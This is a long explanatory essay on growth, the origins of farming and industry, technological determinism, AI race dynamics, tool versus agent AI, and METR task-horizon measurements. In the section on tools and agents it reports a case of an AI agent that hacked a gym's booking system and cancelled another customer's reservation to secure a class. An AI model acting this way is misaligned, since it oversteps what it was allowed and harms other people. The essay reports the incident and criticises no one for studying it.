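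The slowdown in output growth is evidence against a steady acceleration that continues today, but growth could still have accelerated steadily before 1960. The slowdown also fits poorly with Hanson's preferred version, which requires growth to keep rising towards a doubling every six years. It fits most easily with Garfinkel's single transition, after which growth could level off or decline, though this is partly because Garfinkel's account makes few predictions. A slowdown of 60 years would not rule out another jump.

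Feedback between population and ideas could have produced a long acceleration, but societies no longer have more children as they get richer. A new acceleration would therefore need something else that multiplies as output grows and can also come up with ideas, which is why economists have become interested in machines that do research.

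## Whether human dominance could have failed to arise or could be lost

Whether growth came smoothly or in jumps, people might have reached each stage much later than they did, or never. The evidence on this differs between the two biggest changes. People took up farming independently in many places, whereas industry began once, in Britain, and spread from there.

Human power over other species may have needed neither farming nor industry. If hunters caused the extinctions of large animals, they did so separately in Australia and the Americas, before anyone farmed there. That repetition suggests that extinctions were a likely result of people arriving with spears and fire. The later stage of human dominance, with billions of people and their livestock, required farming and then industry.

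### Why farming began many times

Counts of the independent origins of farming vary, partly because one region can contain several places where people domesticated plants. *Spread of the cycles* gives at least 6 to 10 origins, *Let's go fishing* at least eleven regions, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns* up to 19 areas. Even the lowest count means that farming did not come from one chance invention. According to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*, people in Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago. They could not have got the idea from the Middle East, because the sea had already cut off the Americas.

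Modern humans lived without farming for a quarter of a million years or more, then took it up on several continents within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) attributed this timing to climate. Ice-age weather was dry and changed drastically over short periods, which would ruin anyone who depended on next year's crop. They argued that farming was impossible under those conditions and, in the long run, unavoidable once they ended.

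Carbon dioxide may have mattered as much as the weather. According to *Uncooling the planet*, the air held only 180 to 200 parts per million during the coldest periods, and at that level wild cereals barely grew well enough to be worth planting. The concentration later rose to about 270. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* instead argues that seasons became more extreme, which gave an advantage to people who settled down and stored food. These explanations are compatible, and all of them hold that a change in climate started farming. A modelling study reported in the Cosmos article *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger* found that conditions were improving in every known centre when people began domesticating plants there.

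Better weather did not make farming an obvious choice, though, because early farmers often got fewer calories for their work than foragers did. *Spread of the cycles* explains the switch by crowding. As foragers multiply, each extra hour of gathering brings in less food, whereas early farmers could clear another plot and get about as much from it as from the last. Some farming therefore becomes worthwhile above a certain population density, and people can go back to foraging if density falls below that level, as some did. Farming also did not speed up population growth at first. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that the first farmers of the Middle East increased about as fast as hunter-gatherers in western North America.

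The climate explanation is incomplete. About 125,000 years ago the world was roughly as warm as it is today and stayed warm for more than ten thousand years, but archaeologists have found no farms from that time. Modern humans were then few, lived mostly in Africa and had simpler tools. They may also have lacked the knowledge of plants, grinding and storage that people had by 12,000 years ago. The many origins of farming are therefore good evidence that people with that knowledge were likely to farm once the climate allowed it. They are much weaker evidence that *Homo sapiens* was bound to farm eventually, because all of them followed the end of the same ice age.

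### Why industry began only once

Industrialisation's single origin is weaker evidence of luck than it seems. Steam engines and spinning machines reached other countries within decades, so any society that might have industrialised on its own a few centuries later never had the chance. Farming, by contrast, took about 3,000 years to spread from Greece to Britain, which left other regions plenty of time to invent it for themselves.

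If the chance of some society industrialising were 10 per cent in any one century, the chance of it happening at least once would be about 65 per cent over ten centuries and about 88 per cent over twenty. An event that is improbable in any one century can therefore be probable in the long run, provided the conditions for it last.

Jones explored this with a simulated world economy. In each period, the number of new ideas depends on how many people are looking for them and on how many ideas already exist:

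new ideas = δ × L^0.75 × A^0.5

Here L is the number of people looking for ideas, A is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent on L is below 1 because two inventors sometimes find the same thing. L depends on the population and on what Jones calls property rights, the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patrons. As in Kremer's model, new ideas let the population grow until people are rich enough to have fewer children.

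When Jones held the inventors' share at a constant 0.5 per cent, the simulation produced thousands of years of near-stagnation and then an industrial revolution at roughly the right time. But the simulated population was too high throughout, so he adjusted the share period by period until it matched the historical figures. In periods when population fell or barely grew, he set the share to zero and lowered productivity to represent wars and plagues.

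The table shows the result as multiples of the level between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Multiplying the figures for the three causes gives roughly the last column.

| | Property rights | Population | Earlier knowledge | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 27 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 17 | 27 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500 to 1900 | 39 | 38 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

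New ideas per year rose about 110,000-fold. Until 1900 population and property rights contributed about equally, and after that property rights contributed more.

Jones concludes that an industrial revolution of some kind was inevitable in the model, at least for the values he used, but that its date was not. He ran the simulation again with the inventors' share held at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4 per cent, instead of rising to 5 per cent in the twentieth century. The take-off still came, but more than 300 years later than in the original simulation.

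The model also has a condition under which it would never come. Technology has to raise output faster than crowding on a fixed amount of land reduces it. If φ is the exponent on existing ideas, which Jones sets at 0.5, this requires:

0.75 / (1 − φ) > 1/3

With φ at 0.5 the left side is 1.5, so the condition holds easily. It fails only if φ is −1.25 or lower, meaning that every doubling of knowledge would cut each inventor's output of new ideas by more than half. Technology and population would then keep growing, but incomes would stay near subsistence forever.

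The figure of 245 for property rights is much less reliable than the general result. Jones assumed the 5 per cent share for the twentieth century and inferred the earlier shares from population, so anything else that made population grow faster, such as a new crop, would appear in the simulation as better property rights. The results for some periods are clearly wrong. Nobody in the simulation has a new idea between 500 BC and AD 600, when people in China invented paper, or in the seventeenth century, when Galileo and Newton were working and English productivity had begun to rise. Wars and epidemics slowed world population growth in that century, and the method treats slow growth as a lack of invention.

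### The case for coal

Jones's equations leave out energy, which some historians think was decisive. E. A. Wrigley argued that as long as energy came mostly from the land, people could not increase their energy use much faster than their harvests. An acre of managed woodland gives about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Britain mined about 15 million tons in 1800, so replacing it with firewood would have taken about 15 million acres, a quarter of the island. By 1850, replacing the coal would have taken more land than the island has.

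Coal also made the steam engine worth developing. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine, and it burned so much fuel that it was profitable mainly at coal mines, where coal was almost free. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that cheap coal and high wages made such machines profitable in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. Engineers then spent decades making the engines more fuel-efficient, until they were profitable even where coal was expensive. Without the early market, nobody would have had much reason to make these improvements. Kenneth Pomeranz adds that China's main coalfields lay far from its richest region, the lower Yangzi.

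Coal alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. Ironmasters in northern China burned it on a large scale in the eleventh century without one following. Britain's first cotton mills ran on water power. Still, the economists Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields grew faster from about 1800 onwards, and they estimated that coal explains at least 60 per cent of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900. City growth is an imperfect measure of industrialisation, and a comparison of places within Europe cannot show whether a world without coal would have industrialised.

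Coal and good institutions together probably decided where and when industrialisation happened. This does not suggest that industrialisation was a fluke, because many countries have coal and several of them were capable of good institutions. If Britain had had no coal, industry might have begun later in Belgium or Pennsylvania, or grown more slowly using water power and wood.

### The tools that Tasmanians may have lost

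Technology can be lost even if it was likely to develop, and the best-known case is Tasmania. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how people walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago and were cut off when the sea rose. Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century and found about 4,000 people with some 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal people on the mainland coast opposite had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

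The loss is clearest in bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone ones by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappear from sites across Tasmania about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them.

Henrich explains this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally somebody does better than the expert. The next generation then copies that person. If N people are learning, average skill changes in each generation by:

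−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The term with N is positive because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), so harder skills, with a larger α relative to β, need more learners. The threshold is about 620 learners if α/β is 7 and about 1,670 if α/β is 8.

Henrich estimates N in Tasmania at about 800, leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different crafts. With that N, people would have kept improving the easier of those two skills and gradually lost the harder one. This fits the archaeology in one respect, because Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer over the period when bone tools disappeared.

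A rival explanation is that Tasmanians gave up tools they did not need in a cold, wet climate. Henrich counters that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in an even colder place and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. Yet they had barbed spears, seal nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows, which they made in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to believe that climate alone explains the loss of tools, although a single comparison cannot separate the effect of population size from other differences between the two places.

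### Objections to the archaeology and the model

Vaesen and colleagues dispute the basic facts. They say bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Under Henrich's model, harder skills should have been lost first, but Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters after they gave up bone points, and all of these are harder to make.

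The evidence from fishing is doubtful too. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich notes that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that never having developed fishing would be as puzzling as having lost it. He may be right, but only a loss would be evidence that people can lose technology. Much of the difference between Tasmanian and mainland technology could have arisen because mainlanders invented things after the sea had separated the two populations.

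Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that people copy the best expert. In small societies, they argue, children learn mostly from their parents, and if everyone learns only that way, population size makes no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model covered this. If people copy the best expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain them stays the same, and population size stops mattering only when p is zero. They cite fieldwork in which people learn first from their parents and then update from someone more successful. This is a good answer as far as it goes, but the formula assumes that copying a parent loses nothing on average, which is hard to reconcile with the errors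 the model assumes everywhere else.

A more damaging objection is that nobody on a large island can watch everyone. In Baldini's *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (2013), learners see only the people in their own network. Population size then has little effect on skill in most conditions, and network size and the rate of copying errors matter more. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes also found a much weaker effect of population size when they measured complexity by how much a tool's parts depend on one another.

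The two sides ended the exchange closer to agreement than their tone suggests. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said their theory depended little on it. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen and his co-authors said they had never rejected a role for population size outright, only its use to explain the archaeological record.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the general claim, but other evidence supports the idea that skills need enough connected learners. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* describes simulations in which small populations of foragers kept complex culture as long as distant groups passed on skills at least as fast as people forgot them. Real losses of skills may also have occurred in Africa. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, many signs of modern behaviour appear at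 scattered sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappear by about 60,000 years ago and return later. Brains cannot plausibly have got worse and then recovered in so short a time, so the cause was probably social or environmental, unless archaeologists have not found the sites from the gap.

### What would last without upkeep

In Henrich's formula, N is the number of people learning a particular skill. That number is small for many modern skills, so a world with billions of people in contact is less safe from losing those skills than its total population suggests. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* proposes that dividing people into specialist groups lets a society know more in total but makes it more likely to lose parts of what it knows, because fewer people hold each part.

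The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. When officials wanted more of it in the 2000s, they found that the makers had kept few records and that nearly all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out the process again, after delays and at considerable cost. They had laboratories, other specialists and a budget, which an isolated island lacks. A rich, connected society can usually recover one lost skill. Losing many at once would be far more serious, because recovering one skill depends on having others.

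Some effects of human dominance need no upkeep. Mammoths would stay extinct even if every factory closed. But the current size of the human population depends on industry. By most estimates, about half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas.

Farming, and the dense populations that came with it, therefore look likely for any people with the knowledge humans had 12,000 years ago and a mild, steady climate. It is much harder to say whether a species like ours was likely to exist. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and lived for hundreds of thousands of years, but as far as anyone knows they never farmed. Some kind of industrial revolution also seems likely, but that judgement rests on models with assumed numbers, and there is only one historical example. Its start in eighteenth-century Britain, with coal as the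 fuel, looks largely accidental.

The size of the human population and most of the combined weight of people and livestock depend on work that people have to repeat every year. The world's grain stores hold enough for roughly three or four months of consumption.

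## Whether societies choose their technology

The argument about human dominance assumes that people have so far directed their technology, which Ellul and others deny. The strongest form of their view is technological determinism, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the idea that technological change is inevitable and bound to increase indefinitely. If determinism is true, no company or government can decide against building autonomous machines, and warnings about them are pointless.

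### How choice could disappear without thinking machines

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed in June 1863, made an early case that societies do not choose their technology. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by usefulness much as animals are shaped by natural selection, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. Each improvement benefits somebody, so nobody has a reason to stop, and every year more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler expected people to end up like horses and dogs, living comfortably because machines would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Researchers have since tested that conjecture formally.

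People can depend on technology in general and still have a good deal of choice about which technology to have. Billions of people could not survive without fertiliser factories, for example, but they could manage without any particular weedkiller. Butler overlooked this choice in his letter, which is at least half a joke. He ended it by calling for every machine to be destroyed, adding that if people cannot do this, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

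Ellul thought efficiency determines which methods a society adopts. He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it works best, including methods of administration and advertising as well as machines. Once somebody has measured two methods and found one better, he thought, no choice remains. Inventions also create a need for other inventions. In the eighteenth century, faster looms used up thread more quickly than people could spin it, which made spinning machines worth inventing. *Ellul and Technique* calls this growth "self-augmentation" and describes techniques as so tightly linked that a change to one alters the rest.

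But a method is efficient only relative to a goal. A car is the best way to cross a city if the traveller cares most about speed, and a bicycle may be best if they care about money or health. Somebody has to choose the goal, and people disagree about goals. Winner partly defends Ellul by observing that organizations often redefine their goals to fit the techniques they already have, and lose part of the original purpose. For example, a school that sets out to educate children may end up aiming to raise test scores. But people also notice this and complain, and sometimes they change the goal back.

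Winner asked whether three beliefs that most people once took for granted still hold: that people understand what they make, that they firmly control it, and that it is neutral, so that any good or harm comes from how they use it. Specialists know their own small part of modern technology and almost nothing about the rest. Systems such as motorways and power networks seem to grow by their own momentum, and engineers have had to add more technology to manage them. Every technology also makes some ways of living easier and others harder, whatever its users intend.

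Winner illustrates this with the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area in the 1960s for fishing trips, and herders soon bought their own. They could now round up their animals in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter alongside them, and tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the chases exhausted pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, and some sold their animals and gave up herding, so a highly egalitarian society quickly became unequal.

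Each herder had good reasons to choose the snowmobile, but nobody chose its wider effects. Winner calls this technological drift, in which many technologies, each adopted for a narrow purpose, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Drift also weakens democracy, because people can organize to defend an interest only once they know it is under threat. By the time they learn that a technology harms them, they may be able to ask only for compensation.

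Drift is more plausible than determinism because it does not require technology to be heading anywhere in particular. It is also less alarming, since people may still be able to reverse an effect that nobody intended. Winner acknowledges that uncertainty about consequences is not unique to modern technology, and quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned some 2,600 years ago that nobody can tell how an action will end. However, consequences now spread faster and farther than they did then.

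The most recent of these accounts comes from the American geologist Peter Haff, whose concept of the "technosphere" covers the world's energy, transport, communication and financial systems, along with governments and the people who work in all of them. Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) describe the idea in order to dispute it in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*. In Haff's account, people cannot choose their technology because each person is too small a part of these systems to influence them, and the systems follow their own dynamics, perhaps even a physical law. They are also hard to change because people have already invested in them. The owners of a coal-fired power station, for example, want to recover their investment, which is one reason the move to renewable energy has been slow.

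Donges and colleagues accept that such obstacles exist, but think the evidence that technology develops independently of human intentions is at best mixed. They distinguish what individuals can do from what governments and other institutions can do, which is a strong reply to the argument from scale. One voter almost never decides an election, but that does not put the election beyond the voters' collective control. Haff's account also leaves out people's ability to think about what is happening to them and act differently as a result.

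### A refusal that held and one that failed

Donges and colleagues give chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, as one example of a technology that societies successfully refused. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit CFCs and later agreed to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. CFCs had been part of everyday life for decades, so people were giving up something they already relied on.

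The hydrogen bomb shows how an attempt to refuse a technology can fail. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted countries to pledge not to develop it, and noted that other countries could probably detect a test by any country that broke its pledge. In January 1950, President Harry Truman decided to go ahead, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build the bomb first. The United States exploded a full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

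Both cases involved competition, since chemical companies are rivals too. The main difference was how much a country could gain by refusing to cooperate. A country that kept making CFCs would have gained a supply of cheap refrigerant, and the treaty restricted its trade in them. A country that alone possessed the hydrogen bomb might have been able to threaten every other. CFC manufacturers also had substitutes to sell, while the hydrogen bomb had no substitute.

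Detection helped to protect the ozone treaty. Monitoring stations picked up an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. A hydrogen bomb could also have been detected, but only once the other side was already testing a working device. A country would find it harder to respond calmly to that late warning than to one about a refrigerant.

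Societies can therefore still choose when they compete, though competition can make one option look reckless. Truman could have accepted the scientists' advice, and historians still argue about whether the Soviet Union would have responded with restraint. A country can also sometimes refuse a technology without an international agreement. Germany, the other example that Donges and colleagues give, closed its nuclear power stations while its neighbours kept theirs. It may have paid more for electricity, but France gained no power over Germany by keeping its reactors.

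### Whether rivalry makes powerful AI unavoidable

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that the creation of machines far more intelligent than people was inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify three mechanisms in his argument: technological progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines set off an explosion of further intelligence, and people want an advantage over their competitors. Only the desire for an advantage explains why people would build machines they feared. The machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to have them first.

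Whether this follows depends on what a company or country gains by racing alone. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race or wait, and each expects the following payoffs.

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | 3 | 0 |
| The company races, and haste is safe | 4 | 1 |
| The company races, and haste is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If racing is safe, it is the better choice whatever the rival does, and Vinge is right. If racing is dangerous because a company that rushes may lose control of what it builds, waiting is better as long as the rival is likely to wait too. If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above one-half.

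In the dangerous case, the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. A company that thinks powerful AI is inevitable will put p close to zero and race, and its rival will see this and do the same. Fisher and Severini argue similarly, without the numbers, that when people believe AI will transform society, they feel pressure to be first, which speeds up the development they predicted. Vinge's argument may therefore be partly self-fulfilling. That would not make it a less accurate forecast, but it would mean that people could change the outcome by persuading one another that they will wait.

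Fisher and Severini also find that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ mainly about history and philosophy, and much less about the technology itself. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes over long periods. One early forecaster, the American historian Henry Adams, extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law in the early twentieth century. He concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

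The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more careful version. Any one technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks each successor improves faster, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends this pattern back to the beginning of the universe and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. The early historical record is too poor to support such a broad claim.

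AI has advanced a great deal since Fisher and Severini published in January 2025, and doubts about whether machines could match people are now much weaker. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". But evidence that people can build something doesn't show that they must. The hydrogen bomb and the cobalt bomb were both possible, though no country is known to have built the cobalt bomb, which physicists described in 1950.

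### AI that people build only as a tool

Some researchers want to keep the benefits of AI by building it only as a tool. O'Neill and colleagues would give tool-like systems priority over agents. They blame the current direction of AI on an economy that rewards competition, profit and speed. They propose treating AI as a commons, with caps on the resources it uses.

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more specific design, the "scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be true. The system would have no goals in the world and would take no actions. A doctor could ask it which of two drugs is more likely to work, and would then decide what to do. Bengio also suggests using such a system as a safeguard on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the scientist AI would estimate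 the probability of harm, and the agent would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

The main objection is that agents will outcompete tools, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016. Tools are slower because they have to wait for people. If an AI system needs 10 seconds for each of a task's 100 steps, it finishes in about 17 minutes as an agent working alone. Used as a tool, with a person taking 50 seconds to check each result, it needs 100 minutes. A company that insisted on tools would lose work to one that used agents. An agent can also choose which experiment to run or which page to read next, so it may learn faster than a system that waits for questions.

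People can also easily turn a tool into an agent. If a system can identify which action would best achieve a goal, a short program can carry out the action, report the result and request the next one. A ban on agents would therefore have to cover what people do with a tool after they have bought it.

Market behavior seems to support Branwen's view. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) describes how Chinese companies collected answers from American models to train their own. MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, concentrated on coding by agents. Alibaba's later campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and long tasks.

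Partial supervision may be a workable compromise, however. If a person checks only the ten riskiest steps out of 100, the task takes 25 minutes, much closer to the agent's 17 than to the tool's 100. Agents would keep most of their commercial advantage, so a rule requiring approval for dangerous actions is more likely to last than a ban on agents. Bengio's guard could reduce the time further by choosing which steps a person checks. The compromise depends on knowing in advance which steps are dangerous, and it works less well as agents come to take thousands of steps an hour.

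Allowing AI tools but not autonomous agents would require something like the Montreal Protocol, with nearly every country taking part. The tools would also have to do most of what agents do, as the substitutes for CFCs did most of what CFCs had done. Tools might be able to replace agents in answering scientific questions, but probably not in running a business or fighting a cyberattack, where speed matters.

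### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

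In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

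| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | 126 days later |

The table's figures for AI research come from Lifland, whose estimate for the longer wait covers periods of 60 to 90 days. The delayed training run has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model, although researchers can meanwhile use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

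Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because, he says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the 2 to 3 days, since a company can fall six weeks behind schedule with its most important product while the date when AI becomes dangerous hardly moves.

The delay therefore counts against the strictest form of determinism, since a leading company did slow part of its work while close rivals did not. It is a poor test of whether a company could sustain a much longer delay. In the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a software developer notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. Nobody outside the company can check the dates. The developer still believes that some work was delayed,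 because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei relies on competition to spread good behaviour, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic for that reason, and other companies copy the practice to recruit. There is some evidence for this. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. But thezvi adds that neither company has fully kept its promise, and that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, gives its rivals a reason to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

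He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Truman reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb. The strength of this argument depends on how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American advances. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat by itself without losing its lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. But the estimates are rough, and Chinese companies could still do their own research.

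Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so only an agreement with China could provide the time. Such an agreement would be harder to verify than a limit on CFCs or hydrogen bombs, because a training run leaves no trace in the air and doesn't shake the ground. Governments could look for the chips and electricity it uses, or place inspectors inside the companies. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but such a law would not bind China. In his essay, Amodei applauds one step the White House has taken with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

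## When a tool becomes an agent

People who propose building AI only as a tool assume that a tool can be told from an agent. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on who sets the goal, who chooses the steps towards it, how long the machine runs unattended, and whether anyone can stop or correct it.

| | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Time unattended | Who can stop or correct it |
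|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The person holding it | The same person, blow by blow | None | The same person, at once |
| Thermostat | Whoever sets the temperature | The device, by one fixed rule | Months | Anyone who can reach the dial |
| Self-driving car | The passenger, within limits that the company sets | The car | One trip at a time | The passenger or the company |
| AI agent in 2026 | A person sets the task, and the agent sets smaller goals within it | The agent, nearly all of them | Hours, sometimes more than a day | Whoever runs it, if they notice in time |

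A machine can be independent in how long it runs unattended but not in what it can do. A thermostat runs unattended for far longer than any AI agent. If it checks the room once a minute, it makes about 43,000 decisions a month, but it can only turn the heat on or off, so nobody needs to supervise it. A self-driving car has many more options, but all of them are ways of driving, and it cannot respond to a traffic jam by changing the traffic lights. An agent with a computer and an internet connection can do much of what a person could do from a keyboard, so its next step is far harder to predict.

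Agents also make it less clear who sets the goal, because they have to break a large task into smaller goals that the person may never see. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get a place in a full Pilates class. The agent worked out how to do this itself. It hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the gym allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list.

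### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its software tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

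chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour one.

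*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for successive models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. Its GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3 hours, by Lee's rounding, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four to five months.

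An agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can do, not how long it can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

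The estimates become less certain as fewer of the test tasks are too hard for the models. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its existing tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of them relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

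Some critics dispute the time-horizon statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's figure.

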